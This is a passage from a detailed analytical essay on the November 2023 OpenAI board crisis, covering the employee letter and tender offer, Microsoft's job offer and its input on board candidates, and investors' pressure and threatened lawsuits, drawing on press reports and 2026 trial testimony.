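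Aschenbrenner is also the best named witness to pressure from colleagues. He said he had not signed "despite pressure to do so", but did not describe the pressure or say who applied it. Toner told the TED AI Show that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had lost her seat because of the staff's revolt, so she would prefer this explanation to sincere disagreement. Still, the circumstances were enough to make people nervous, because the executive who might soon be back in charge of their pay had put her name first, colleagues could see the list, and by Monday evening only about 23 names were missing.

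Regret about signing the letter is harder to document than pressure to sign it, partly because of how OpenAI treated people who left. Fortune (2024) describes a non-disparagement clause, first reported by Vox, under which former employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Anyone who left and regretted signing could have lost that equity by saying so. The lack of public regret before mid-2024 is therefore weak evidence that nobody had any.

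### The share sale

Money was the motive outsiders suspected most. One person replied to Voss on X that of course the value of her profit interests mattered.

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were in the middle of a tender offer, a sale in which outside investors buy employees' holdings at a set price. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading the offer, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shontell reports that it was due to end at the beginning of December and that the buyers had not yet wired any money. She thought the deal was "as good as dead without Altman". Employees could not sell their profit interests on an exchange, so for many of them the offer was a rare chance to turn a large sum on paper into cash.

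The share sale went ahead after Altman returned. Gwern's bibliography includes a 2023 news report headlined "OpenAI Gives Employees Extra Month to Opt Into Plan to Sell Shares".

The timing made the dismissal financially costly for nearly everyone on the staff. They did not necessarily all sign for the money, though, and a worked example suggests why the link between their losses and their signatures is weaker than it looks.

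### A hypothetical employee with $2 million

A hypothetical employee has profit interests worth $2 million at the tender price, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If Altman returns, she can sell all of them. If he does not return and most of the staff leave, they are worth $200,000. If Microsoft hires her, it replaces them with $1 million of its own stock. All of these figures except the $86 billion valuation are assumptions.

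| Hypothetical outcome | If she signs | If she does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns (with or without a Microsoft offer) | $2 million | $2 million, and possibly her managers' suspicion |
| Altman does not return, Microsoft hires all comers | $1 million, by moving | $1 million, by moving |
| Altman does not return, no Microsoft job | $200,000, by staying despite the threat | $200,000, by staying |

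Signing the letter could affect an employee's wealth only by making Altman's return more likely. The letter did not commit anyone to resign, and according to its text, the Microsoft jobs were open to all employees, including those who had not signed.

Suppose that the 747 signatures together raise the chance of Altman's return from 20% to 70%. If an employee has no Microsoft job to go to, his return is worth $1.8 million more to her than the alternative, so the letter is worth $900,000 to her. If she has one, the difference is $1 million and the letter is worth $500,000. If each signature contributes equally, hers is worth about $1,200 without the Microsoft job and $670 with it.

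The tender offer therefore gave her a very strong reason to hope the letter would work but hardly any reason to sign it herself, since 746 other people could sign. Signing also had almost no downside for her. When someone has so little to gain or lose by signing, mild loyalty, irritation with the board or one awkward question from a manager is enough to decide the matter. An outsider could learn very little from her signature about which of these led her to sign.

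The Microsoft job makes Altman's return less valuable to her, because she has somewhere to go if he stays out. But it also makes her threat to resign believable, because she would rather move for $1 million than stay for $200,000. Without the job, she would give up $200,000 by resigning, and the directors could reasonably guess that she was bluffing.

Her calculation also depends on how many others sign. If only 20 people had signed, the directors could have ignored or fired them, and OpenAI would have survived. Her profit interests might still have been worth, say, $1.5 million, and she would have lost half a million by leaving for Microsoft. With 747 signatures, the directors cannot punish the signers without emptying the company. If the threat works, nobody has to leave, and if it fails, she can move with nearly all her colleagues or change her mind. The people who signed in the middle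 of the night took more risk than those who signed on Monday afternoon, although most of the senior managers signed with them.

Real employees' prospects varied. On the day of Nadella's announcement, SemiAnalysis speculated that Microsoft would replace the "now worthless" profit interests with its own equity, giving people who had been at OpenAI for several years more than $10 million each. If staff expected something similar, some of them had little to lose financially from Altman's defeat, and money explains their signatures even less well.

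Employees risked little by signing the letter, so 97% is a poor estimate of how many would have left. But the directors could not find out the true figure without risking the company, and OpenAI would have been in serious trouble if even a third of its staff had left.

### The people who did not sign

Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that he was one of about eight people who did not sign, and Aschenbrenner agreed that there were not many. He thought the most senior of them were Leike and Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had helped found the company. The count of 747 signatures leaves 23 employees who did not sign, some of whom may have been on leave or out of reach.

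Aschenbrenner objected that the letter did not call for an independent board, which he considered basic corporate governance. The letter does contain the words "lead independent directors", so he presumably meant that nothing in it would have made the new board independent of Altman. Both he and Leike wanted the directors to resign, so refusing to sign did not necessarily mean supporting the board. The number of signatures somewhat understates how many employees wanted the directors gone and overstates how many would have left for Microsoft.

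OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information, which he disputes. He said that before he was fired, a lawyer asked him about his loyalty to the company and what he had done during the board crisis. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi, lists Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the employee letter first among the reasons for his dismissal, but warns that only his side of the story is public. Aschenbrenner gave more weight to a security memo he had sent to board members. His account does not prove that OpenAI punished people for withholding their signatures, but it would do little to reassure anyone who had worried about that in November.

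Later departures show a clearer difference between the two groups. Sherwood News reports that by September 2024 only 41 of the 702 people on one leaked version of the letter, about 6%, had left OpenAI. In a public tally of departures, at least 19 of the roughly 68 people missing from that version, or 28%, had left. Many of them came from the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024, so they may have left because of what happened to their work and not because of the letter. The figures suggest that most signers were content with OpenAI after Altman returned, but they cannot show whether those people would have left if he hadn't.

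### Did the letter force the board out?

A Fortune (2023) article published three days after the settlement credits the threat of mass resignations with ending the crisis. The order of events supports part of that claim.

Sutskever changed his mind before 700 people had signed the letter. His name was already on the version with 505 signatures, so at most 504 people signed before him. The true number could be far lower, because the names may not be listed in the order people signed. He must have signed between Sunday night, when he told staff that Altman was not coming back, and 6 am the next morning. His post on X is more likely to have influenced the 240 or so people who signed after the first 500. He posted at 5:15 am, less than an hour before reporters had a list of about 500 names, and most of those people had probably signed by then. The Farnam Street notes present the post as the moment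 that "changed everything", which probably overstates its effect.

The claim is harder to support for the three independent directors. According to press reports, they had been ready in principle to resign on Saturday, before any letter was public. On Monday they lost the support of Sutskever in the morning and of nearly all the remaining staff by the evening, but they still did not resign. The Irish Times reports that they were prepared to test whether employees would carry out the threat. It also cites an internal memo about "intense discussions" to reunite the company, which were due to continue on Tuesday. Over 700 employees had almost certainly signed by the time staff heard that negotiations were under way again. But private contacts may never have stopped, so the signatures cannot fully explain why the talks reopened.

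Murati had predicted this resistance when she told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and she was right that the letter would not make them give in immediately. But if they had not cared at all, the signatures could not have moved them, and they would have had little reason to settle on Tuesday night. She wrote before the list of signatures was published and before Sutskever had signed, when losing the whole staff was still hypothetical and so easier to say one could accept.

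Almost every employee had signed by Tuesday, so a rising count can't explain why the directors agreed to a settlement that day. The delay itself may have put more pressure on them. Each day without a settlement made it more likely that employees would start accepting other jobs, and the directors had no workforce to rebuild with. The agreement also differed from what the employees had demanded. Taylor joined the board, but Hurd did not, and D'Angelo kept his seat although the letter called for every director to resign. The employees had made it close to impossible to run OpenAI without Altman, but the three directors still had enough power to bargain over the terms of his return.

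## Microsoft's job offer: internal messages, plans and testimony

The first employees to sign the letter were threatening to move to a company that Microsoft had not yet registered. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the registration papers on Saturday 18 November, the day after the dismissal. Nadella had publicly backed Murati as Altman's replacement on Friday, so within about a day Microsoft went from accepting the board's decision to making plans with Altman.

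### A call just before noon

Murati phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors spoke to Altman on Friday. Nadella had to leave a meeting to hear the news, according to The Wealth Advisor. Scott wrote that weekend that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck" and that the directors had told her of their plan late Thursday night, which means they had decided by 16 November.

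At the trial, Toner agreed that the directors had not asked Microsoft or any other investor or customer for input, according to Robertson and colleagues. Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Nadella's first public response was calm. On Friday, he wrote in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Microsoft had a long-term agreement giving it "full access to everything we need" and remained committed "to Mira and the team". He did not mention Altman. Nadella had customers to reassure and had known about the dismissal for only a few hours, so his statement did not necessarily mean he accepted it, though the directors could have read it that way.

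At 7:42 the next morning, Nadella texted Altman to arrange a conversation. Altman was busy with what he described as a board call, so Nadella told him to phone afterwards and added, "I have one idea." GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk litigation, reproduces the exchange. The idea is unknown because they discussed it by phone. If Altman meant OpenAI's own board, he was talking to the directors again less than 20 hours after they dismissed him.

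### Kevin Scott's explanation to colleagues

On 19 November, Scott replied by email to Frank X. Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, copying Nadella, company president Brad Smith and two others. *Why Sam Altman was fired* prints the email in full. In it, Scott traced the dismissal to two quarrels between Sutskever and Altman.

One quarrel was over computing power. OpenAI's Applied division, which ran ChatGPT and the service for outside developers, was getting staff and chips that the Research division wanted for training new models. Scott thought Altman was right to press Microsoft for more capacity, and that the researchers didn't see how few chips they would have had without Applied's success. The other quarrel was personal. Altman had promoted Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, and put him in charge of the main research directions. Scott wrote that Sutskever "had a very, very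 hard time with this".

Scott added that in a normal company, someone who lost such an argument would accept the decision or quit, but Sutskever was also a founder and a director. Scott thought the other directors had been easy to persuade because two of them were "effective altruism folks" and none had enough experience running things. He also faulted them for not seeking advice on how to replace a chief executive.

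The email is good evidence of what Microsoft's leaders believed that Sunday, but much weaker evidence of why the directors acted. Scott did not mention Altman's honesty, the safety reviews or the Startup Fund, and nothing he wrote suggests that he had seen Sutskever's memos. His remark about inexperience is hard to apply to D'Angelo, who ran his own company. Scott also had a commercial reason to sympathise with Applied, because Microsoft made its money from products, not research. He was at least partly right about Pachocki, since Sutskever's own memo complained about how Altman had divided the research leadership. But Sutskever's feelings about a rival cannot explain the votes of the other three directors, who did not work at OpenAI and had their own grievances.

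Scott described Murati only as a shocked messenger, so he evidently did not know that she had supplied most of the screenshots. Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that he had asked the directors for a reason and never received anything more specific than the phrase "consistently candid". According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's first concern was whether fraud, financial misconduct or a security problem had led to the dismissal. Nadella told the jury there "must have been some jealousies or communications or what have you", and that the board's handling of the dismissal was "amateur city, as far as I'm concerned".

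Nadella had received Scott's email, so his talk of jealousy does not independently confirm Scott's explanation. His complaint about the directors' silence is more persuasive, because the employees and Altman made the same complaint. But Murati also knew the reasons for Altman's removal, having provided several of them. She texted Nadella repeatedly from Friday onwards and, if his testimony is accurate, did not tell him the reasons either.

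### A subsidiary and a bill for $25 billion

On Saturday Nadella sent Altman a message from Smith, who was also Microsoft's top lawyer. Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and could file the papers when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". He added that it was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head", and Altman replied "kk".

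GeekWire gives the time of this message as 8:25 pm, apparently Pacific, which would be 32 hours after the dismissal and about three and a half hours after the board let the deadline for its resignation pass. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella testified the lawyers finished within 24 hours. If the exhibit's time is in UTC, as the times on some other exhibits seem to be, the message arrived at 12:25 pm Pacific. That is closer to 24 hours and would mean that Microsoft had its plan ready before the board's deadline. Either way, Altman had the plan more than a day before Nadella announced that Altman was joining Microsoft.

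The cost estimate probably came after the job offer. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that absorbing the OpenAI team would have cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the stakes they would have lost. The number seems to have come from OpenAI, since it matches the lower of the two estimates in Lightcap's text to Altman and Nadella, which left out Sutskever's stake. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*, explains that the three were discussing OpenAI's finances because Nadella had already offered to hire its staff.

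The Information, quoted by Siegler in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, reported that the day after Lightcap's texts, Scott publicly promised that Microsoft would hire every OpenAI employee who resigned and match their pay, and that the board rehired Altman that night. Scott therefore made his promise on Tuesday 21 November, and Lightcap sent his figures on Monday.

Nadella had promised much less in his post on Sunday night, saying that Altman and Brockman would come "together with colleagues". By early Monday, employees claimed in their letter that Microsoft had assured jobs for everyone. Someone at Microsoft had presumably said so in private, but the staff who signed overnight were relying on a promise that Microsoft had not made publicly and whose cost it may not yet have worked out.

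The tender offer under way that November valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so the employees' stakes of $25 billion to $29 billion came to between 29% and 34% of the company. Siegler says the stakes were close to the value of the whole company because he uses a valuation of $29 billion. Divided among 770 people, $25 billion averages about $32 million each, though early employees presumably held far more than recent ones.

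### Why the offer was believable

The estimated cost of the offer was nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI since 2019, but the company could afford it. By early Monday afternoon in New York, *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* (Jones, 2023) credited the announcement with raising Microsoft's value by more than double that estimate. Investors did not yet know the estimate and might have been less enthusiastic if they had.

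Microsoft also had most of what the staff would need in order to continue their work. Piedmont Exedra lists what the two companies had exchanged over three deals. Microsoft had built supercomputers specially for OpenAI and ran its cloud computing. In return it held an exclusive licence to make commercial products from OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, the 2023 agreement covered everything OpenAI developed before or during its term, except AGI, and let Microsoft place up to 20 of its employees inside the company. (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, has the 2023 rights extending to AGI, but Piedmont Exedra dates that change to 2025, which agrees with the filing.)

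During the crisis, Nadella described this position to the podcaster Kara Swisher, saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". In court he explained that "below" meant computing power, "around" meant the service for developers and "above" meant Microsoft products such as its Copilot assistant. He said he had wanted to reassure customers who feared that everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

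Microsoft did not have enough people who could build the next model. Nadella testified that it had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire's report from the courtroom. A licence to existing models quickly loses value if the people who made them leave to build better ones at Google. Microsoft therefore needed OpenAI's researchers about as much as the researchers would have needed Microsoft's computers, and the directors could see this without knowing anything about the subsidiary.

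The offer was only a statement of intent. Moving several hundred people would have meant negotiating pay with each of them, and OpenAI's other investors might have sued. Altman later wrote that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening", but by Tuesday morning he was bargaining over a new OpenAI board. Even so, the directors could not safely assume that Nadella was bluffing, because if they were wrong, they would lose most of the staff to a company that could put them straight back to work.

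### Whether Microsoft wanted the staff or Altman's return

In his deposition, Nadella said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if "all these people leave and they go to our competition". Microsoft was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so it helped for Nadella to seem less eager to poach OpenAI's staff, but Microsoft's finances support his account.

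In early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92 billion on its investment, which would have to come from OpenAI's future profits, according to planning documents described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If Altman returned and the staff stayed, Microsoft would keep its claim on those profits and pay nothing more. If it hired the staff, it would spend $25 billion and own whatever they built next, but its claim on OpenAI's profits would be worth very little. If the staff joined Google or founded a new company, Microsoft would lose them as well as the profits.

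Nadella had good reason to fear a new company. He testified that what began as people leaving had turned into "talking about creating a new company". Siegler adds, from later testimony and messages, that the leaders of Google and Meta were calling Altman and Brockman that weekend. Nadella also testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other", and he seems to have cared more about keeping the group together than about who employed it.

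Nadella's actions suggest that he was not set on emptying OpenAI. In the post that welcomed Altman to Microsoft, he also wrote that he looked forward to working with Shear, and on Tuesday he spent part of the day helping Altman find directors for OpenAI. He did have a reason to take the staff, because hiring everyone would have ended Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. In a 2022 email quoted by WIRED, he had complained that it made no sense to spend so much on OpenAI "and not have control of destiny". In another, he worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft.

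People Matters reports that Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. According to The American Bazaar, he also said he had wanted to help Altman return. He could have wanted to help without making demands, and Microsoft did not need to demand anything when it was prepared to hire the entire staff. It is harder to accept his statement, reported by Luciano-Adams, that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", because offering them all jobs weakened the board's control.

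### The search for acceptable directors

On Monday Nadella told interviewers that "surprises are bad" and that OpenAI's governance had to change. Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, noted that Nadella did not say clearly whether Microsoft would push for its own board seats. The next morning Altman started a text thread with Nadella, Scott and Smith by sharing "a positive update, ish", which was that Shear was talking to the remaining directors about a board of five. The four men discussed candidates in the thread that day.

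The court first released the thread with the candidates' names blacked out. A trial exhibit later showed many of the names, and GeekWire published the list.

| Candidate | Who raised the name | Response in the thread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Apparently Altman | No from Nadella, "strong strong no" from Scott | Not appointed |
| Bing Gordon, games executive and former Amazon director | Scott | Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection | Not appointed |
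| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | No objection reported | Joined in March 2024 |
| Ursula Burns, former head of Xerox | Nadella | No objection reported | Not appointed |
| Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore, both with Netflix ties | Smith | Scott agreed on Kilgore | Not appointed |
| Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb | Unclear | "Great" from Scott | Not appointed |
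| Six others, including Jeff Weiner, formerly of LinkedIn | Scott | No objection reported | Not appointed |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Already in the plan | "Too risky" from Smith | Appointed |

Scott also offered to quit Microsoft for six months and serve himself, "not really serious", and Nadella gave that a thumbs down.

Altman then proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, under which he would return as chief executive without a board seat. Smith objected that this would put Altman's future in the hands of Summers, whom he called smart "but so mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept it, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night. GeekWire places the proposal in the evening but times Altman's closing thanks to the group at 2:38 pm, so the order of the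 messages is more reliable than the reported times.

Those three became the new board. Microsoft's executives had suggested 13 or 14 people by Nadella's count, none of whom got a seat at first. Others had suggested Taylor. The employee letter named him on Monday, and McCauley testified that Altman had put him forward for the board months earlier. Microsoft was more successful at keeping people out, since neither Greene nor Gordon was appointed, but Summers joined despite Smith's warning. GeekWire calls Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". That description fits Greene, whom Altman seems to have dropped once Nadella said no, but not Summers, whom the independent directors had apparently accepted and Altman could not easily replace.

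### Influence and control

Musk alleged in his lawsuit that Microsoft had "methodically entrenched itself" in OpenAI and helped engineer a coup against the nonprofit's board. After Nadella testified, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that a "fully for-profit, giant corporation" had essentially chosen the directors of a charity.

Nadella's reasons for rejecting Greene and Gordon are the best evidence for this view. He acknowledged that he objected because they had ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. A nonprofit might have its own reasons to avoid such directors, but Nadella was protecting Microsoft. None of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety, and when Musk's lawyer asked why, he answered that he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He wanted a board mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Altman's last message to the group, in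 which he promised "a long-term configuration you can really depend on", also reads like a report to someone whose approval he needed.

Microsoft replied that it had been asked for an opinion and had no way to enforce it. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. Asked what Microsoft could have done in that case, he said, "None." Michael Wetter, who handled corporate deals for Microsoft, testified that the company had "zero voting rights", and Taylor said that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. Challenging the lawsuit more broadly, Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen argued in his opening statement that Musk had changed his position on OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). Another Microsoft lawyer had Nadella confirm that Musk,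 who had his phone number, never complained to him about any of three major steps in the partnership.

Microsoft had one formal veto. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Wetter testified that these rights still applied to the 2025 restructuring. The directors could dismiss Altman without Microsoft's approval, but they probably would have needed it to complete the merger with Anthropic that they discussed on the first weekend.

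Microsoft influenced Tuesday's outcome but did not control it. It could not appoint anyone, and the independent directors kept D'Angelo on the board and got Summers appointed. Microsoft's influence came from Altman, who would not have wanted to return to a company whose main partner distrusted its board. The independent directors' only similar reason to please Nadella was his offer to employ OpenAI's staff.

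The documents may exaggerate even this influence. GeekWire describes the exhibits released in January 2026 as a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims, and his lawyers had reason to publish messages in which Microsoft gave orders or approvals but not those in which it held back. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI made a similar complaint about extracts from Brockman's diary. The missing evidence could also support Musk's claims. Much of the weekend's discussion took place by phone, including Nadella's "one idea", his conversations with directors and any call he made to Summers. If he or anyone else at Microsoft told a director that OpenAI's access to computing power was at risk, that would not appear in a text thread with Altman.

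### What the offer changed for the directors

In testimony reported by Luciano-Adams, Toner said Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and all the other employees "changed the calculus for us" on the board about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. It "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

Her reference to the mission probably explains more than her reference to leverage. Before the offer, a director could think that OpenAI's collapse would scatter its staff and might slow the race towards AGI. Toner had told the executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Once Nadella had posted the offer, a collapse would most likely have led the same people to continue their work at Microsoft, with the same computers and a licence to the same technology. Microsoft answered to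 shareholders and had no nonprofit above it, so even a director willing to sacrifice OpenAI would have struggled to see how that helped the mission.

Toner had some reason to stress Microsoft's role, because it makes the outcome look less like a result of the board's own silence. The order of events also limits how much the offer can explain. According to press reports, the directors were ready in principle to resign on Saturday, before Nadella had offered anything in public, and they held out for another 46 hours after he did. Employees were also threatening to leave before the offer. Scott recorded that a "whole horde" of researchers had told Altman and Brockman on Friday that they would resign, and Nadella said he made the offer because employees were planning to quit en masse. His offer then made quitting safer, so more people could threaten to do it.

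The directors may have felt this pressure before Sunday night. Altman had known since Saturday that Microsoft would take him and his colleagues, and he spent Sunday negotiating at OpenAI's offices. If he mentioned the subsidiary there, the directors knew when they appointed Shear that the staff could move to Microsoft. Otherwise, they learned of it from Nadella's post a few hours later.

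## Investor pressure: press reports and contract terms

Microsoft's job offer threatened OpenAI's other investors. If the staff moved, Microsoft would get the people who built the models, while the venture capital firms would keep a claim on the profits of a company with almost no staff. On Tuesday 21 November, *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) named Khosla Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Thrive Capital as the likely losers. All three wanted Altman to succeed somewhere, but only his return to OpenAI would protect the money they had already invested.

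### What the four venture firms did

Thrive Capital, a New York firm founded by Joshua Kushner, has the best-documented role. In *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023), Brad Lightcap said he phoned Kushner within an hour of learning of the dismissal. They talked around the clock for the next five days. Lightcap had expected a panicked investor, but he said Kushner asked how he and the company were and offered to help.

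In *The New World* (Stern, 2025), a magazine profile of Kushner, Altman described Kushner's work as more purposeful. He said Kushner stayed in his hotel room for 72 hours and worked "very strategically, very effectively, to get things back on the rails". Kushner said that after finding a missed call from Altman, he and his partners "just immediately went to war".

All three men had business reasons to praise the relationship. Their accounts are good evidence that Kushner was in close contact with OpenAI's managers from Friday, but they don't describe what he did. Stern is more specific, writing that Thrive apparently used its connections at Microsoft, pressured other investors, shaped press coverage and prepared class action lawsuits. But Kushner refused to discuss the details, and Stern relied mainly on public sources, so this account may only repeat earlier press reports.

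Those earlier reports relied on anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* named Thrive and Microsoft as helping to organise Altman's return. According to Unique Tokens' *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO*, Thrive and Sequoia had been in touch with Microsoft and Altman. One of its sources, a leading investor, was confident of removing the board by the end of the weekend. That investor overestimated the investors' power, since the directors held out until Tuesday night.

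Sequoia may have been more committed to OpenAI's founders than to the company. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO* cites a CNBC source who said Sequoia would support whatever Altman and Brockman chose to do, which could have meant a new company. That article and Mollman's *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return* (2023) both name Tiger Global as one of several investors working to reinstate Altman, but neither describes anything Tiger Global did on its own.

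Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, criticised the board under his own name in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article for The Information. He blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and mocked Toner's job title. The Information disclosed that his firm had invested in OpenAI. The article evidently came out before Altman's return, since a photograph of him was captioned "former CEO".

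| Investor | Reported action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thrive | Kept in constant contact with OpenAI's managers | Named: Lightcap, Altman and Kushner |
| Thrive | Helped Microsoft organise Altman's return | Anonymous |
| Thrive | Prepared lawsuits and shaped press coverage | No source named, and Stern hedges |
| Sequoia | Contacted Altman and Microsoft, and offered Altman support | Anonymous |
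| Tiger Global | Worked for Altman's return | Anonymous |
| Khosla Ventures | Attacked the board in print | Named: Khosla's signed article |

None of these accounts cites a court record. Musk sued Microsoft but not the venture firms, so the lawyers in his case had less reason to collect the firms' messages.

Mollman also reports that investors were reviewing possible directors, including Bret Taylor. This is weak evidence that the investors chose the new board. Altman had suggested Taylor months earlier, and the directors were vetting candidates too, according to Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023), in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*. By Sunday, several people involved in the talks expected Taylor to join.

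### What the investors had agreed to

OpenAI's investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and The Wall Street Journal reports that Thrive and the others learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did.

When it created the capped-profit company, OpenAI (2019) explained that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the company's duty to its charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork highlighted this in a large purple box at the start. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. Khosla Ventures was already an investor then, so it could hardly have called the merger talks with Anthropic a breach of OpenAI's promises.

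OpenAI Global, the capped-profit company, warned investors in its operating agreement that they could lose everything and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that OpenAI used the same agreement to create a contractual duty to put its mission first. An investor who sued over lost profits would therefore have been relying on a contract that ranked profit below the mission.

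An agreement dated 10 April 2023 for Aestas, LLC (2023), a Delaware company whose members held interests tied to OpenAI's profits, had similar terms. The company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. Members needed its consent to sell their interests or withdraw, and withdrawing did not entitle them to their money back. A member who withdrew had to sign a general release of claims within 60 days or lose its units. The company could force out a member if it decided in good faith that keeping that member would seriously harm the company's interests. The company might have tried to use this power against a member who sued, but a court might not have allowed it, and large investors may have negotiated separate terms.

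Most of the venture firms had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023, according to *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). The sale valued OpenAI at $29 billion, so $300 million was about 1% of the company. Thrive's investment of nearly $130 million was worth less than half of 1%, yet The Wall Street Journal calls Thrive the second-largest shareholder after Microsoft. Even with ordinary voting shares, these firms could not have outvoted the other shareholders. In an ordinary start-up, they would have needed to negotiate a board seat or a veto for any formal power, and OpenAI's structure gave them neither.

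### The threatened lawsuits

Two people told Mathews on Monday that some of the firms were exploring legal action against the directors, though it was unclear what the firms would allege. One of the two people believed that several firms would share the cost. Reuters also reported that day, in an article carried by Carrier Management (2023) and citing unnamed sources, that investors were working with legal advisers but might not sue.

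One possible claim was that the directors had breached their duty of care by dismissing Altman without enough preparation. Nonprofit directors owe that duty to the organization, and a state attorney general normally enforces it. Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters that nobody was exactly in the position of an injured investor. He thought the employees had more leverage over the board than the venture firms did.

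Investors could instead have argued that the people running the capped-profit company owed duties to them as its members. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, said that OpenAI's use of a limited liability company might protect the directors further, because such a company can narrow those duties. He thought that investors who found a way to sue would still have a "weak case", since companies have wide legal latitude to make decisions, such as firing a visionary founder, even if those decisions turn out badly.

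A claim of self-dealing might have avoided that last problem, because courts are less forgiving when directors profit from their own decisions. Investors could have pointed to D'Angelo's product Poe, which Brockman considered a competitor to ChatGPT. They would have needed evidence that Poe influenced his vote, and nobody has produced any.

No investor is known to have sued before the settlement, and none of the directors' published testimony gives fear of a lawsuit as a reason for settling. Even a weak lawsuit can frighten part-time directors, who would have to find lawyers and hand over their messages. But the best-documented legal threat that weekend came from OpenAI's own lawyer, and it did not make Toner resign.

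### Talk of a worthless company

Investors also discussed writing down their holdings to zero. According to a column by Matt Levine of Bloomberg, excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI is still an $86 billion nonprofit*, several were "noisily" saying they would do so. GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale* reports only that investors were considering it, and neither source names any of them.

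A write-down changes the value that a fund reports to its backers but takes no money out of OpenAI. Talk of write-downs could still worry employees, whose profit interests would be worthless for the same reason as the investors' stakes. The investors also had an obvious motive to make the board's decision look as expensive as possible.

Investors' estimates of OpenAI's value recovered quickly. After Altman returned, Khosla said that the company was "the same or better off than it was last Thursday" and still deserved its $86 billion valuation, according to GZERO Media. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans Share Sale Following Leadership Turmoil* reports that the employee share sale was still expected to use that valuation. The earlier figure of zero was a forecast of OpenAI's value if Altman and the staff left.

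### The share sale and a rival company

Thrive's strongest leverage was that it had not yet paid its part of the tender offer. Stern reports that the firm had agreed to provide $400 million of the $500 million. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) cites a report that the sale was in its final stages.

Stern also writes that Thrive had $700 million of its own money at stake. That is the amount the firm had committed to OpenAI, apparently including the $400 million for the unfinished sale. Thrive would have lost much less if it could have cancelled the purchase. It might have wanted to cancel because, as Shontell explains, a buyer in a tender offer has low priority for repayment if the company collapses.

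None of the independent directors held equity, so withholding the money could hurt them only by turning employees against them. Thrive did not need to threaten anyone, because employees could see that the sale depended on Altman's return. Even if the directors approved the sale, they could not make it attractive to a buyer.

Venture firms could also have funded the new company that Altman's group was planning. The Wall Street Journal reports that he expected to decide as soon as that weekend whether to pursue it or return to OpenAI. Thrive's largest fund was $3.3 billion, about an eighth of the $25 billion that Microsoft would later expect to pay for the whole team. A new company could have paid people partly in its own shares, but it would have needed a lot of computing power. Investors could plausibly have hired Altman, Brockman and the leading researchers this way, though probably not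 all 770 employees at once.

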